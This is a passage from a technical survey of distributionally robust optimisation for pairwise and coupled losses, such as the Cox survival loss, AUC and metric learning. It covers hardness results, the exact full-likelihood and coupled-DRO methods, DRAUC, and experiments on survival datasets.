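The modeller chooses $\beta$, between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$, which is positive. $N_i$ is the negative log of the probability the model gave to what happened to patient $i$, so it depends only on that patient. The sum is a ranking loss, which compares a patient who died with everyone observed for longer. Suppose the model gives patient $i$ a 0.3 chance of surviving beyond the step at which $i$ died, and patient $j$ a 0.8 chance. With $\sigma=0.5$, this pair adds $e^{-1}=0.37$ to the sum. If the predictions were swapped, it would add 2.72.

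Hu and Chen write all such losses in one form, $\frac1n\sum_i L_i(\theta;\mathcal{A}_i)$. The adjacency set $\mathcal{A}_i$ contains the references, which are the other examples that enter the loss of anchor $i$. In the Cox loss, the adjacency set of a patient who died contains every other patient with $Y_j\ge Y_i$, and that of a censored patient is empty. For AUC with positives as anchors, each adjacency set contains all the negatives. If every adjacency set is empty, as in DeepHit with $\beta=1$ and several other survival models, standard DRO applies unchanged.

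The size of an adjacency set affects who appears badly served. If a Cox model gives 1,000 patients the same score, the first to die has a loss of $\log 1000=6.9$, while a patient who dies when ten remain under observation has a loss of $\log 10=2.3$. DRO on these losses would give more weight to the early death, even though the two patients' scores are identical.

### From a linear to a quadratic worst case

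For an ordinary loss, the risk under weights $q$ is $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$, which is linear in $q$. The weights don't change the losses $\ell_i$, so we can find CVaR's worst weights by sorting the examples by loss. The argument for the dual needs the same fact. Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Nonlinear Distributionally Robust Optimization*, identify this linearity as the reason researchers have been able to turn DRO problems into ones a computer can solve.

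Now let $L_{ij}$ be the loss on the pair $(i,j)$, with $L_{ii}=0$. If the population shifts towards a subgroup, that subgroup supplies more of the anchors and more of the references. The weights therefore apply to both members of a pair, and the risk is

$$\sum_i\sum_j q_iq_jL_{ij}=q^\top Lq.$$

Example $i$'s loss is now $\sum_j q_jL_{ij}$, which depends on everyone else's weight. There is no fixed list of losses to sort.

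The smallest useful case has three examples, of which the model puts the first two in the wrong order:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad q^\top Lq=2q_1q_2.$$

With equal weights, the risk is 2/9. Moving weight $t$ from example 2 to example 1, along the direction $(1,-1,0)$, changes the risk to $2/9-2t^2$, which curves down. Moving weight $2t$ from example 3 and giving $t$ to each of the other two, along $(1,1,-2)$, changes it to $2(1/3+t)^2$, which curves up. The risk is therefore neither concave nor convex in the weights.

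If the risk were concave in the distribution, any local maximum would be the worst case, and a gradient method could find it. If it were convex, some worst case would lie at a corner of the ambiguity set, where nearly every example has either no weight or the largest weight allowed. Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani extend DRO to risks that are not linear in the distribution, but their method for finding the worst distribution assumes a concave risk.

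Some pairwise risks do meet that condition. The variance, one of their examples, is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, or $q^\top Lq$ with $L_{ij}=(x_i-x_j)^2/2$. Along any direction $d$ whose entries sum to zero, $d^\top Ld=-(\sum_i d_ix_i)^2$, which is never positive, so the variance is concave in $q$. A ranking loss need not give a concave risk, as the three-example matrix shows.

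### How hard is it to find the worst weights?

A theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus links this kind of problem to cliques. A clique in a graph is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Let $A$ be a matrix with a one for each pair of joined vertices and zeros elsewhere, and let $\omega$ be the size of the largest clique. The theorem gives

$$\max_{q\ge0,\;\sum_i q_i=1}q^\top Aq=1-\frac1\omega.$$

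In *Self-concordance is NP-hard*, Lim (2013) concludes that maximising a quadratic over such weights is NP-hard because finding $\omega$ is NP-hard too. An algorithm that always solved an NP-hard problem quickly could also be used to solve a large class of problems with no known fast method.

Lim does not discuss DRO, so the next step is a derivation from the theorem. If each example is a vertex, two examples are joined when their pair loss is 1, and all other pair losses are 0, then $L$ is the matrix $A$. A method that could always compute the worst-case risk could then also find the size of the largest clique, which is the largest set of examples in which every pair has a loss of 1. In the three-example matrix, the largest clique has two examples, and the worst-case risk is $1-1/2=0.5$, with half the weight on each of the first two examples.

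The theorem does not cap individual weights, but a short argument extends the hardness result to CVaR. Let the cap be $1/k$, where $k=\alpha n$ is a whole number. If the graph has a clique of at least $k$ vertices, equal weights on its members satisfy the cap and give a risk of at least $1-1/k$. If it has no such clique, every choice of weights gives a risk below $1-1/k$, even without the cap. Computing the capped worst-case risk therefore determines whether the graph has a clique of size $k$, which is hard even when $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, such as a tenth.

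The derivation allows any pattern of zeros and ones in $L$, but some losses cannot produce every pattern. In AUC, each wrong pair joins a positive to a negative, so no clique has more than two members. If a model ranks examples with distinct outcomes, the largest clique of wrong pairs is the longest list of examples that the model ranks in reverse order, which is easy to find. The hardness result covers pairwise losses in general but does not establish how hard the problem is for AUC and other rankings by a single score.

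Gradient methods can still increase $q^\top Lq$, but they may stop at a local maximum below the worst case. Suppose that three examples have a loss of 1 on all three of their pairs, two other examples have a loss of 1 with each other, and all other losses are 0. Putting half the weight on each of the two gives a risk of 0.5, and any small change lowers it, so a gradient method would stop there. The true worst case puts a third of the weight on each of the three and gives 0.67. *Solving the Maximum Clique Problem with Symmetric Rank-One Nonnegative Matrix Approximation* (2015) cites a related result. If the zeros on the diagonal of $A$ are replaced with one half, each local maximum corresponds to a clique that no other vertex can join, though a larger clique may exist.

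In the Cox loss, the weights also enter the logarithm. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, write the weighted loss as

$$-\sum_i q_i\Delta_i\Big[f(X_i)-\log\sum_{j:\,Y_j\ge Y_i}q_je^{f(X_j)}\Big].$$

The three patients from before have $e^f$ values of 1, 1 and 4. With equal weights, the bracket for patient 1 is $\log(6/3)=0.69$. If patient 1's weight stays at 1/3 but patient 2's becomes 1/6 and patient 3's becomes 1/2, patient 1's bracket rises to $\log 2.5=0.92$. Swapping the weights of patients 2 and 3 lowers it to $\log 1.5=0.41$. Kim and colleagues note that the closed-form weights do not apply to this loss and that methods based on the dual are hard to use. They update the weights by gradient steps instead.

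### Shared references and minibatches

Even after solving the optimisation problem, a modeller would need to know that a low worst-case loss on the training data implies a low worst-case loss on new data. The standard proofs of this treat the $n$ loss terms as independent draws from one distribution, but terms that share references are dependent, as are pairs that share a patient.

For average-loss training, statisticians can handle this dependence because an average over all pairs is a U-statistic, which has a well-developed theory. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) reviews such results, including one in which, with $n$ examples, a random sample of about $n$ pairs preserves the usual error rate of $1/\sqrt n$. These results do not transfer directly to DRO, which averages over each anchor's references and then compares that average with the threshold $\eta$. Because of the threshold,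 the objective is no longer an average over pairs.

Training in minibatches adds another problem, since each anchor is usually compared only with the references in its own batch. Suppose every example has a true anchor error of 0.2, so none is worse off than any other. In batches of 11, each anchor has 10 references, and about 12% of anchors will have four or more wrong comparisons by chance. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, calculated on these noisy errors over many batches, is about 0.44 instead of 0.2. DRO would therefore upweight anchors that happened to draw difficult references. This bias is upward, whereas Levy and colleagues found a downward bias when they computed the worst case of an ordinary loss inside each batch.

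The Cox loss is especially sensitive to the batch, so whether a patient counts as badly served can depend almost entirely on which other patients are drawn. In a cohort of 1,000 patients with equal scores, a patient who dies when ten remain under observation has a loss of 2.3. If the same patient is in a random batch of ten, there is about a 92% chance that none of the other nine in the batch is still under observation at that time, which makes the loss exactly zero.

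Small reference sets do less harm in average-loss training. Hu and Chen describe work by Kvamme and colleagues, who compared each patient with a single random reference and often predicted about as accurately as with the full Cox loss. With DRO, however, the number of references helps define the objective. Hu and Chen's individual risk assumes a fixed number of random references, so changing that number changes each patient's risk and possibly which patients have the highest risk.

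### Reweighting anchors, examples or pairs

A modeller can avoid the quadratic problem by reweighting something else, but the guarantee then covers a different error. Suppose six patients die in the order 1 to 6, and the model ranks them, from highest risk to lowest, as 2, 3, 1, 5, 6, 4. The model misorders four of the 15 pairs: patient 1 with patients 2 and 3, and patient 4 with patients 5 and 6. Let $\alpha$ be one third, so a protected subgroup has at least two patients. The table leaves out comparisons of a patient with themselves.

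| What the weights apply to | Worst case | Error that it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 0.40, with half the weight on each of patients 1 and 4 | Anchor error of every subgroup with at least a third of the patients |
| Both members of a pair | 1.00, for example with half the weight on each of patients 1 and 2 | Within-group error of the same subgroups |
| Pairs, each with its own weight | 0.80, on the four wrong pairs and one correct pair | Average error of any set with at least a third of the pairs |

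When only the anchors are reweighted, the references keep their usual weights, so each patient's loss is a fixed number and the risk is linear in the weights. Patients 1 and 4 each have two wrong comparisons out of five, and the others have one each, so the worst case is patients 1 and 4. But the model orders these two correctly, so their within-group error is zero. Patients 1 and 2 have a lower anchor error, 0.3, but a within-group error of 1.

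Anchor reweighting gives only a weak bound on within-group error. In a large population, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of a protected member's references come from the member's own group, so the within-group error is at most $1/\alpha$ times the worst-case anchor error. At $\alpha=0.1$, a worst-case anchor error of 0.05 guarantees only a within-group error of at most 0.5, which is the error of random ordering.

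Reweighting both members of each pair bounds within-group error directly, but it introduces the quadratic problem. It also gives little weight to comparisons between the subgroup and everyone else. If the model ranked a whole minority too low but in the right internal order, shifting all the weight to the minority would make the weighted error disappear.

If each pair has its own weight, the risk is again linear in the weights. *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (Ma and Lejeune, 2020) takes this approach for AUC. Ma and Lejeune give each of the $M$ positive-negative pairs a starting weight of $1/M$ and consider all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of this starting distribution. In one version only the weights can change, and in the other the pairs' features can change too. Both become convex problems. They wanted to improve performance on new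 data after training on small samples, not to protect subgroups.

Free pair weights may not describe any population. In the example, the worst case puts weight on the pair of patients 1 and 2 and on the pair of 4 and 5. Any population that contains all four patients also contains the pair of 1 and 4, which the model orders correctly, but free pair weights can leave it out. The minimum share must also drop from one third to one fifteenth to cover the within-group error of patients 1 and 2, because their pair is one fifteenth of all pairs. At that share, the worst case also covers many sets of pairs that correspond to no subgroup.

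### Using the standard formula anyway

The simplest approach is to calculate each $L_i(\theta;\mathcal{A}_i)$ on the full dataset and put the results into the standard dual as if they were ordinary losses. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* does this with the Cox loss under the name DRO-COX, and acknowledges that this invalidates the theory. In their later paper, Hu and Chen apply the same shortcut to other survival losses. They report that it works well in practice, but that they have no justification for expecting it to.

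Some of the algebra still holds, because CVaR bounds subgroup averages for any list of numbers, however they were computed. On the training data, the shortcut therefore bounds the average loss term of every large subgroup, with the references at their usual weights. For AUC, this bounds the surrogate for anchor error. The bound is not the worst case when the whole population shifts, because that would also change the references.

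There is no proof that the bound carries over to new data. The standard proof requires the terms to be independent and to estimate a loss defined for a single example. Hu and Chen suspect that $L_i(\theta;\mathcal{A}_i)$ does not correspond to any such loss when the adjacency sets are not empty. In the Cox loss, for example, the sum inside the logarithm grows in proportion to the dataset size $n$, so each death's loss rises with $\log n$, while the losses of censored patients stay at zero. The gap between these losses, and therefore the weight DRO gives to each patient, depends on the size of the dataset.

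## Which methods keep all the data together?

Some methods compare every example with the whole dataset. Some of these add variables that summarise the references, so that each example has its own loss term. Others keep the coupled loss and search for its worst-case weights by gradient steps. Hu and Chen's sample splitting (split DRO) instead takes the anchors from one part of the data and the references from the other, which it holds fixed. Each anchor then has a loss of its own, so standard DRO applies, but that loss uses only some of the available comparisons.

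### One loss term per patient in the Cox model

The Cox loss couples patients because the baseline hazard $h_0$ has cancelled out of it. Hu and Chen put the baseline back. Let $H(t)$ be the baseline rate accumulated up to time $t$. A patient with score $f(x)$ survives to time $t$ with probability $e^{-e^{f(x)}H(t)}$. For a censored patient, the likelihood of the record is this probability at the time of the last observation. For a patient who died, it is the same probability multiplied by the death rate at that moment. Minus the logarithm of the likelihood is

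$$\ell_i=-\Delta_i\big[f(X_i)+\log h_0(Y_i)\big]+e^{f(X_i)}H(Y_i),$$

which contains nobody else's features.

The baseline is unknown, so the method learns it together with the model. Let $t_1<\dots<t_m$ be the times at which patients died, with $t_0=0$, and let $w_k=t_k-t_{k-1}$ be the gap before $t_k$. The baseline is constant within each gap, with value $e^{\psi_k}$ in the $k$th, so $H(t_k)=\sum_{l\le k}w_le^{\psi_l}$. Hu and Chen also move each censored patient's time back to the time of the last death before it. The parameters $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_m$ are the auxiliary variables that separate the patients.

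Norman Breslow showed in 1972 that this full likelihood leads back to the Cox loss. If no two patients die at the same time, setting the derivative with respect to $\psi_k$ to zero gives

$$e^{\psi_k}=\frac{1}{w_k\sum_{j:\,Y_j\ge t_k}e^{f(X_j)}}.$$

With these values, each death contributes its Cox loss plus $\log w_k$, and the terms with $H$ add up to one per death. The total therefore differs from the Cox loss only by an amount that doesn't depend on the scores, so minimising either gives the same model.

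However, the two losses divide the total differently among the patients. Suppose that patients 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example die at times 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

| Patient | $e^{f}$ | Cox loss | Full-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2.47 |
| Total | | 3.40 | 6.40 |

In the Cox loss, patient 3's mistakenly high score raises only the other patients' terms, but in the full likelihood patient 3 has the largest loss. The full likelihood also gives censored patients their own losses, so a patient who is still alive when the study ends despite a high predicted risk counts as badly served.

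DRO applies directly to these losses. Hu and Chen train as they would with an ordinary loss, except that each gradient step updates both $\theta$ and $\psi$. They note that the derivation is specific to the Cox model and does not easily extend to other coupled survival losses.

### How exact is the exact method?

Hu and Chen call this the exact approach, as opposed to sample splitting, which changes the loss. It is exact for average-loss training. Under DRO the weights vary, and the amount that was constant begins to matter. With weights $q$ and no tied deaths, minimising over $\psi$ gives

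$$\min_\psi\sum_i q_i\ell_i=C(q)+\sum_i q_i\Delta_i\big(1+\log w_i-\log q_i\big),$$

where $C(q)$ is the weighted Cox loss, with the weights inside the logarithm as well, and $w_i$ is the gap before patient $i$'s death. This follows from repeating Breslow's calculation with weights.

The term $-q_i\log q_i$ favours even weights. In the three-patient example, let $\alpha$ be two thirds, so that no weight may exceed one half. The worst case for the weighted Cox loss puts half the weight on patient 3 and the other half on patient 1 or patient 2. With the same model and cap, the worst case for the full likelihood gives patients 1, 2 and 3 weights close to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

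The term $\log w_i$ makes a patient's loss depend on the gap between that patient's death and the previous one. If patient 2 had died at time 1.01 instead of 2, the loss of 1.98 would have fallen by 4.6, although no score or ordering had changed. Recording times in months instead of years multiplies every gap by 12, which adds 2.48 to the loss of each patient who died but doesn't change the loss of censored patients. This doesn't affect average-loss training, but DRO would shift weight towards the patients who died.

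A separated loss can also differ from the original because of the order of the maximum and the minimum. For any loss $F$ that depends on a distribution $Q$ and auxiliary variables $v$,

$$\max_Q\min_vF(Q,v)\;\le\;\min_v\max_QF(Q,v).$$

The left side is the robust version of the original loss, because each distribution gets its own auxiliary variables $v$. A separated method minimises the right side, which uses a single choice of $v$ for all distributions. Suppose that $Q$ can be one of two distributions, one with every score at 0 and the other with every score at 1, and that the loss is the average of $(s-v)^2$ over the scores $s$. Each distribution has zero loss with its own best $v$, so the left side is 0. The best single $v$ for both is one half, which makes the right side 0.25. If the set also contains the even mixture of the two distributions, the left side rises to 0.25 and the gap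 disappears.

For the Cox model, this gap is always zero. The weighted full likelihood is linear in $q$ and convex in $\psi$, and the CVaR and chi-squared sets are convex, so by Sion's minimax theorem the maximum and minimum can be swapped for any fixed model. The extra sum above is therefore the only difference from the weighted Cox loss. It makes the problem easier because the loss that includes it is a minimum of functions linear in $q$ and so is concave in $q$, while the weighted Cox loss need not be.

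On the training data, the exact method bounds the average full-likelihood loss of every large enough subgroup, with one baseline shared by everybody. Extending this bound to new patients takes more care than it appears to from the single loss terms, because the number of baseline parameters grows with the number of death times. The baseline is also zero after the last death in the training data, so a new patient who dies later has an infinite loss.

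### AUC as a saddle point

Ying, Wen and Lyu separated the examples in an AUC loss in 2016, for a squared surrogate. If a positive has score $s$ and a negative has score $t$, the loss on the pair is $(1-s+t)^2$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the mean scores of the positives and the negatives. Expanding the square and averaging over all pairs gives

$$\operatorname{Var}_+(s)+\operatorname{Var}_-(t)+(1-a+b)^2.$$

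Of the four patients from the first section, the two who died had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, with mean 0.65 and variance 0.0625. The two who survived had scores of 0.6 and 0.2, with mean 0.4 and variance 0.04. The total is 0.665, the same as the average squared loss over the four pairs.

Each part of this expression is the result of a small optimisation problem. A variance is the smallest average squared distance from any one number, so the method can treat $a$ and $b$ as free variables and minimise over them. The last part needs a maximum over another variable, $c$:

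$$(1-a+b)^2=1+\max_c\big\{2(1+c)(b-a)-c^2\big\},$$

where the best $c$ is $b-a$. The loss is now a saddle-point problem, a minimum over $a$ and $b$ and a maximum over $c$. If $p$ is the share of positives, an example with score $s$ contributes

$$g=\begin{cases}(1-p)\big[(s-a)^2-2(1+c)s\big]-p(1-p)c^2&\text{if positive,}\\[2pt]p\big[(s-b)^2+2(1+c)s\big]-p(1-p)c^2&\text{if negative.}\end{cases}$$

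The average of $g$ at the saddle point, divided by $p(1-p)$, is the average pair loss minus one. A minibatch doesn't need to contain any pairs, because $a$, $b$ and $c$ carry the information about the other class. The amount of computation grows with the number of examples instead of the number of pairs.

At the saddle point, each positive's bracket equals its average loss against all negatives, up to a constant shared by all positives. For example, the patients with scores of 0.4 and 0.9 have average pair losses of 1.04 and 0.29, so their brackets differ by 0.75. Reweighting the terms while $a$, $b$ and $c$ stay fixed would therefore protect anchor error. If the three variables adapt to the new weights, the references are reweighted too, and the objective becomes the pairwise loss of the reweighted population.

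### DRAUC

In *DRAUC*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023) use this saddle-point form to train for the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. Doing this directly would nest a minimum over the model, a maximum over distributions, a minimum over $a$ and $b$, and a maximum over $c$. They know of no algorithm for this, so they move the minimum over $a$ and $b$ outside the maximum over distributions, which by the inequality above gives an upper bound on the robust loss. Sion's theorem does not guarantee that the bound equals the robust loss, because $c$ multiplies the scores' averages under $Q$, so the objective is not concave in $c$ and $Q$ together.

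Dai and colleagues then replace the distance limit with a penalty that has a multiplier $\lambda$, and swap the minimum over $\lambda$ with the maximum over $c$, which can raise the bound again. In training, the algorithm takes several gradient steps on the images in each batch to raise the penalised loss, then updates the model and the auxiliary variables. They prove that, with high probability, the robust loss on the population exceeds the training objective by at most a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee concerns their upper bound, so it holds even if the bound is loose.

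DRAUC assigns infinite transport cost to changing a label, so every distribution in the set has the same share of positives as the training data. Fixing this share loses no generality for AUC, which does not depend on how common each class is. It also keeps $g$ valid, because the average of $g$ would no longer match the pairwise loss if reweighting raised the share of positives while $p$ kept its old value. To use the saddle-point form for subgroups with different death rates, a modeller should therefore reweight positives and negatives separately.

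Even with fixed class shares, a single distance budget can be used mostly to move the rarer class. Dai and colleagues consider a case where all positives score $x_+$ and all negatives score $x_-$. Moving every example to the overall mean removes all separation between the classes and requires an average squared distance of $p(1-p)(x_+-x_-)^2$, where $p$ is the share of positives. With one positive at 0.99 and 99 negatives at 0.01, the mean is 0.0198 and the average squared distance is about 0.0095. (The paper gives 0.0097, apparently because it leaves out the square.) With equally many positives and negatives, it would be about 0.24. In the unbalanced case, the positive moves nearly all the way to the negatives but keeps its label, so the model trains on what is effectively a mislabelled example.

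Their second version, called distribution-aware, therefore gives positives and negatives separate budgets. On degraded CIFAR10 photographs, it had a higher AUC than the single-budget version in six of eight comparisons. On degraded Tiny-ImageNet photographs, it did so in only three of six.

Both versions did better than the same saddle-point loss without DRO when the test images were degraded. In the smaller of two networks trained on CIFAR10, with 20% positives, the distribution-aware version reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.853 without DRO. With 1% positives, the values were 0.661 and 0.639. On clean images, DRAUC was slightly worse, at 0.938 against 0.944 with 20% positives and 0.687 against 0.689 with 1%. These results support using DRAUC to protect against degraded inputs, but Dai and colleagues did not measure the error of any subgroup.

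One version of Ma and Lejeune's robust AUC model lets the pairs' features change. The same patient's features can change differently in each pair, so the worst case may not describe any set of patients. DRAUC changes each example once and uses the changed example in all of its comparisons.

For survival models, Jin, Wise and Paschalidis applied a Wasserstein set to Cox regression in 2025. A short calculation shows what such a set can protect. If the score is linear, $f(x)=\theta^\top x$, the Cox loss of a patient who died is

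$$\log\sum_{j:\,Y_j\ge Y_i}e^{\theta^\top(x_j-x_i)}.$$

If each patient's features can move by at most $\delta$, each exponent and the loss rise by at most $2\delta\lVert\theta\rVert$. Penalising large coefficients therefore limits the damage from small errors in the features. This benefits all patients but gives no extra weight to a badly served minority.

### Finding the worst weights inside the Cox loss

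Kim and colleagues keep the weighted Cox loss $C(q)$ and look for its worst weights directly. Since a search for high losses also finds corrupted records, they combine it with a search in the other direction:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{q'}\;\max_{q}\;C(q),\qquad q'_i\le\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)n},\qquad q_i\le\frac{q'_i}{\alpha}.$$

The weights $q'$ describe the data after the method has removed up to a share $\epsilon$ of it as suspected outliers. The weights $q$ describe the worst subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of this cleaned data. For an ordinary loss, the solution is to drop the highest losses and average the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the rest. With the Cox loss, removing one patient changes the losses of others, so the method needs gradients.

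Write $S_i(q)=\sum_{j:\,Y_j\ge Y_i}q_je^{f(X_j)}$ for the weighted sum inside the logarithm. The gradient for patient $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_k}=\Delta_k\big[\log S_k(q)-f(X_k)\big]+e^{f(X_k)}\sum_{i:\,Y_i\le Y_k}\frac{q_i\Delta_i}{S_i(q)}.$$

The bracket is the patient's own loss as an anchor, and the sum measures how much the patient, as a reference, raises other patients' losses. For the three patients at equal weights, the gradients are 0.86, 0.88 and 1.37, so patient 3 gains weight despite having the lowest bracket. Each gradient is 1.10 below the patient's full-likelihood loss in the table, so both methods initially shift weight towards the same patient. The methods diverge as the weights become uneven, and they would differ from the start if the gaps between deaths were unequal.

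The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Multiply each weight $q_i$ by the exponential of a step size times its gradient, then rescale and apply the caps. With a step size of 1, the three equal weights would become 0.27, 0.28 and 0.45.
2. Find the average gradient of the patients whose weights lie strictly between zero and their cap.
3. For each patient at the cap, take the amount by which the gradient exceeds that average and divide it by $\alpha$. This estimates how much the worst-case loss would rise if $q'_i$ were slightly larger.
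4. Multiply $q'_i$ by the exponential of minus a step size times this estimate, then rescale and apply the caps on $q'$. If no patient is strictly between zero and the cap, leave $q'$ unchanged.
5. Take a gradient step on the model, using the weights $q$.

Unlike sample splitting and the exact method, the objective with $\epsilon=0$ and the true worst weights covers the Cox loss within every subgroup with a share of at least $\alpha$. Like any method that reweights both members of a pair, it gives little weight to comparisons across groups. With $\epsilon>0$, the objective can omit members of a minority if the method wrongly treats them as outliers.

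The convergence proof is local. It assumes that the method finds the exact, unique global worst weights before each update of $q'$, that this solution changes smoothly, and that the algorithm starts close enough to a strict local minimum with a small enough step. Under these conditions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. In the experiments, however, the algorithm updates $q$ only once per model update, with a step size of 0.01. Over 200 rounds, a constant gradient difference of 0.5 would multiply the ratio of two patients' weights by $e \approx 2.7$, if neither reached a cap. The algorithm may therefore remain some way from the worst weights. Kim and colleagues do not give a bound for new data.

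The method is fast for a search over the full dataset. In a timing test with 100 iterations on the larger of the two datasets, it took 0.8 seconds for a linear model, while split DRO took 18.1 seconds and the exact method took 0.2 seconds.

### Tests with corrupted survival times

In the simplest simulation by Kim and colleagues, 90% of 3,000 training records come from a majority, 8% from a minority and 2% from outliers. One of the two features affects the minority's risk in the opposite direction from the majority's, and the outliers' risk pattern is the reverse of the majority's. The standard Cox model had a worst-group C-index of about 0.55, while coupled DRO with $\epsilon=0.05$ reached almost 0.70. With $\epsilon=0$, coupled DRO's results fluctuated widely during training, as did those of split DRO.

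In a harder simulation with ten features and 50% censoring, the results depended strongly on $\epsilon$. With 500 training records, 2% of them outliers, the worst-group C-index was 0.522 at $\epsilon=0.02$ but 0.458 at $\epsilon=0.05$, about the same as the standard model's 0.456. With 1,000 records, $\epsilon=0.01$ worked best, and the C-index at $\epsilon=0.02$ was only 0.455. The standard deviations were about 0.05, so these runs cannot identify the best $\epsilon$ precisely, but they do show that trimming too much can remove most of the benefit.

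The real datasets were METABRIC, with 1,793 breast cancer patients, and FLC, with 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or over. Kim and colleagues divided METABRIC into four groups by oestrogen-receptor status and age above or below 60, and FLC into four by sex and the same age split. For linear models, they corrupted the training data by reversing the risk scores of the 2% of patients with the highest fitted risk and drawing new survival times to match. They left the validation and test data clean. They chose the settings of the DRO methods without group labels, by minimising the average of the largest 10% of validation losses.

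The table gives the worst-group C-index for linear models, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | METABRIC, corrupted | METABRIC, clean | FLC, corrupted | FLC, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised Cox | 0.501 (0.058) | 0.575 (0.047) | 0.618 (0.038) | 0.629 (0.039) |
| Split DRO | 0.574 (0.030) | 0.583 (0.034) | 0.626 (0.037) | 0.629 (0.038) |
| Exact DRO | 0.459 (0.057) | 0.550 (0.053) | 0.609 (0.037) | 0.620 (0.038) |
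| Coupled DRO | 0.613 (0.028) | 0.607 (0.029) | 0.631 (0.036) | 0.631 (0.036) |

On METABRIC, corruption lowered the regularised Cox model's result by 0.074 and the exact method's by 0.091, but barely changed coupled DRO's. Coupled DRO also led on clean data, so resistance to outliers cannot be the only reason for its lead. On FLC, the largest difference between any two methods was 0.022 with corrupted data and 0.011 with clean data, both well below the standard deviations. The smallest METABRIC group has 134 patients, about 27 of them in the test set, and the lowest of four noisy estimates is biased downwards.

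The compared methods also differed in more than their objectives. For linear models, coupled DRO used a penalty on large coefficients and 200 gradient steps, whereas split DRO and the exact method used no penalty and 100 steps of a different optimiser. A penalty can reduce the influence of outliers. The tests therefore do not show how much of the gain comes from keeping the data together, or whether the exact method did poorly because of its loss or its training.

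With small neural networks, coupled DRO's advantage depended on the amount of corruption. On METABRIC with 5% of training records corrupted, coupled DRO had a worst-group C-index of 0.585, compared with 0.533 for split DRO and 0.508 for an ordinary neural Cox model. At 2% corruption, coupled DRO had 0.571 and the ordinary model 0.572, while an older Cox estimator designed to handle outliers and adapted to the network had 0.586. On clean METABRIC data, the ordinary model was slightly ahead of coupled DRO, at 0.584 to 0.575. On clean FLC data, the ordinary model and coupled DRO were also close, at 0.608 and 0.605, while split DRO had 0.623.

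Split DRO did worse under a second kind of corruption on FLC. Kim and colleagues added copies of the patients who had died soonest and gave the copies new survival times near the median. For linear models, the worst-group C-index was 0.644 for coupled DRO, 0.618 for the regularised Cox model and 0.579 for split DRO, whose standard deviation rose to 0.092.

Despite ordering patients better, the linear coupled model predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the regularised Cox model. Its integrated Brier score, which measures error in the predicted probabilities, was 0.119 on corrupted FLC data, against 0.100 for the Cox model, and 0.120 against 0.093 on clean data. Coupled DRO may compress patients' scores towards a common value while still ordering them well. This would not affect the C-index, which depends only on the order of the scores.

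Kim and colleagues' tail losses, which average the largest 5% of test losses, fit this explanation. On METABRIC, a model that gave all 359 or so test patients the same score would have a tail loss just under $\log359=5.88$, because the largest losses would belong to the earliest deaths. With corrupted training data, the linear models had tail losses of 5.84 for coupled DRO, 5.83 for split DRO and 6.31 for regularised Cox. A model can therefore have a low tail loss even if its scores barely distinguish between patients. Choosing settings by validation tail loss may favour such models. Split DRO had a slightly lower tail loss than coupled DRO, but also a lower worst-group C-index.

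## When can pairs, or groups of pairs, be reweighted directly?

If each pair $(i,j)$ has its own weight $p_{ij}$, the risk is linear in the weights, so a method can find the worst case from a formula or by sorting the pairs by their losses $\ell_{ij}$. However, the pairs with the largest losses may not all belong to one subgroup. Restricting how weight can move between pairs can bring the guarantee closer to a subgroup's error.

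### The hardest pairs in a batch

Deep metric learning trains a neural network to represent images as vectors, with similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The network learns from pairs labelled as similar or dissimilar, most of which are dissimilar. A batch of 640 photographs with five from each class has 1,280 similar pairs and about 200,000 dissimilar ones, so the dissimilar pairs dominate the average loss.

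Qi, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple and Effective Framework for Pairwise Deep Metric Learning*, replace the average over the batch with a worst case:

$$F(\theta)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{U}}\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}(\theta).$$

At each update, the method finds the worst weights for the current losses, then takes a gradient step on the model with those weights fixed. If the pair losses are smooth and the worst weights are unique, this step follows the exact gradient of $F$. The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ determines the batch loss:

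| Allowed pair weights | Resulting batch loss |
|---|---|
| Any weights that sum to one | The largest pair loss |
| At most $1/K$ on each pair | The average of the $K$ largest pair losses, which is CVaR over pairs |
| Within a chi-squared radius | Under certain conditions, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation |
| Any, with a KL penalty of strength $\gamma$ | A smooth loss with weights proportional to $e^{\ell_{ij}/\gamma}$ |

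A single outlier can determine the largest loss, so Qi and colleagues tested two alternatives, the $K$ largest losses and the KL penalty. They also tested a balanced version of the first, which uses the $K/2$ hardest similar pairs and the $K/2$ hardest dissimilar pairs.

Researchers had already designed several losses that emphasise hard pairs, mostly by trial and error. Qi and colleagues show that three of them follow from DRO if each anchor has its own weights, which sum to one over its similar pairs and to one over its dissimilar pairs. With a KL penalty of strength 1, this gives the gradient of the lifted-structure loss, provided no loss has been cut off at zero. An adjustable penalty gives HAP2S_E, a loss that weights an anchor's pairs exponentially. The multi-similarity loss adds an imaginary pair with zero loss to each set. If an anchor's real pairs are all easy, much of its weight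 can then go to the imaginary pair, so the anchor has little influence on the update.

The experiments measured recall@1, the share of query images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. All five DRO variants beat the best earlier result on each of three datasets. On bird photographs, they scored 67.3% to 68.1%, compared with 65.7% for the multi-similarity loss. On cars, they scored 85.4% to 86.4%, compared with 85.2% for an ensemble of models. On clothes, they scored 90.7% to 91.3%, compared with an earlier best of 89.7%.

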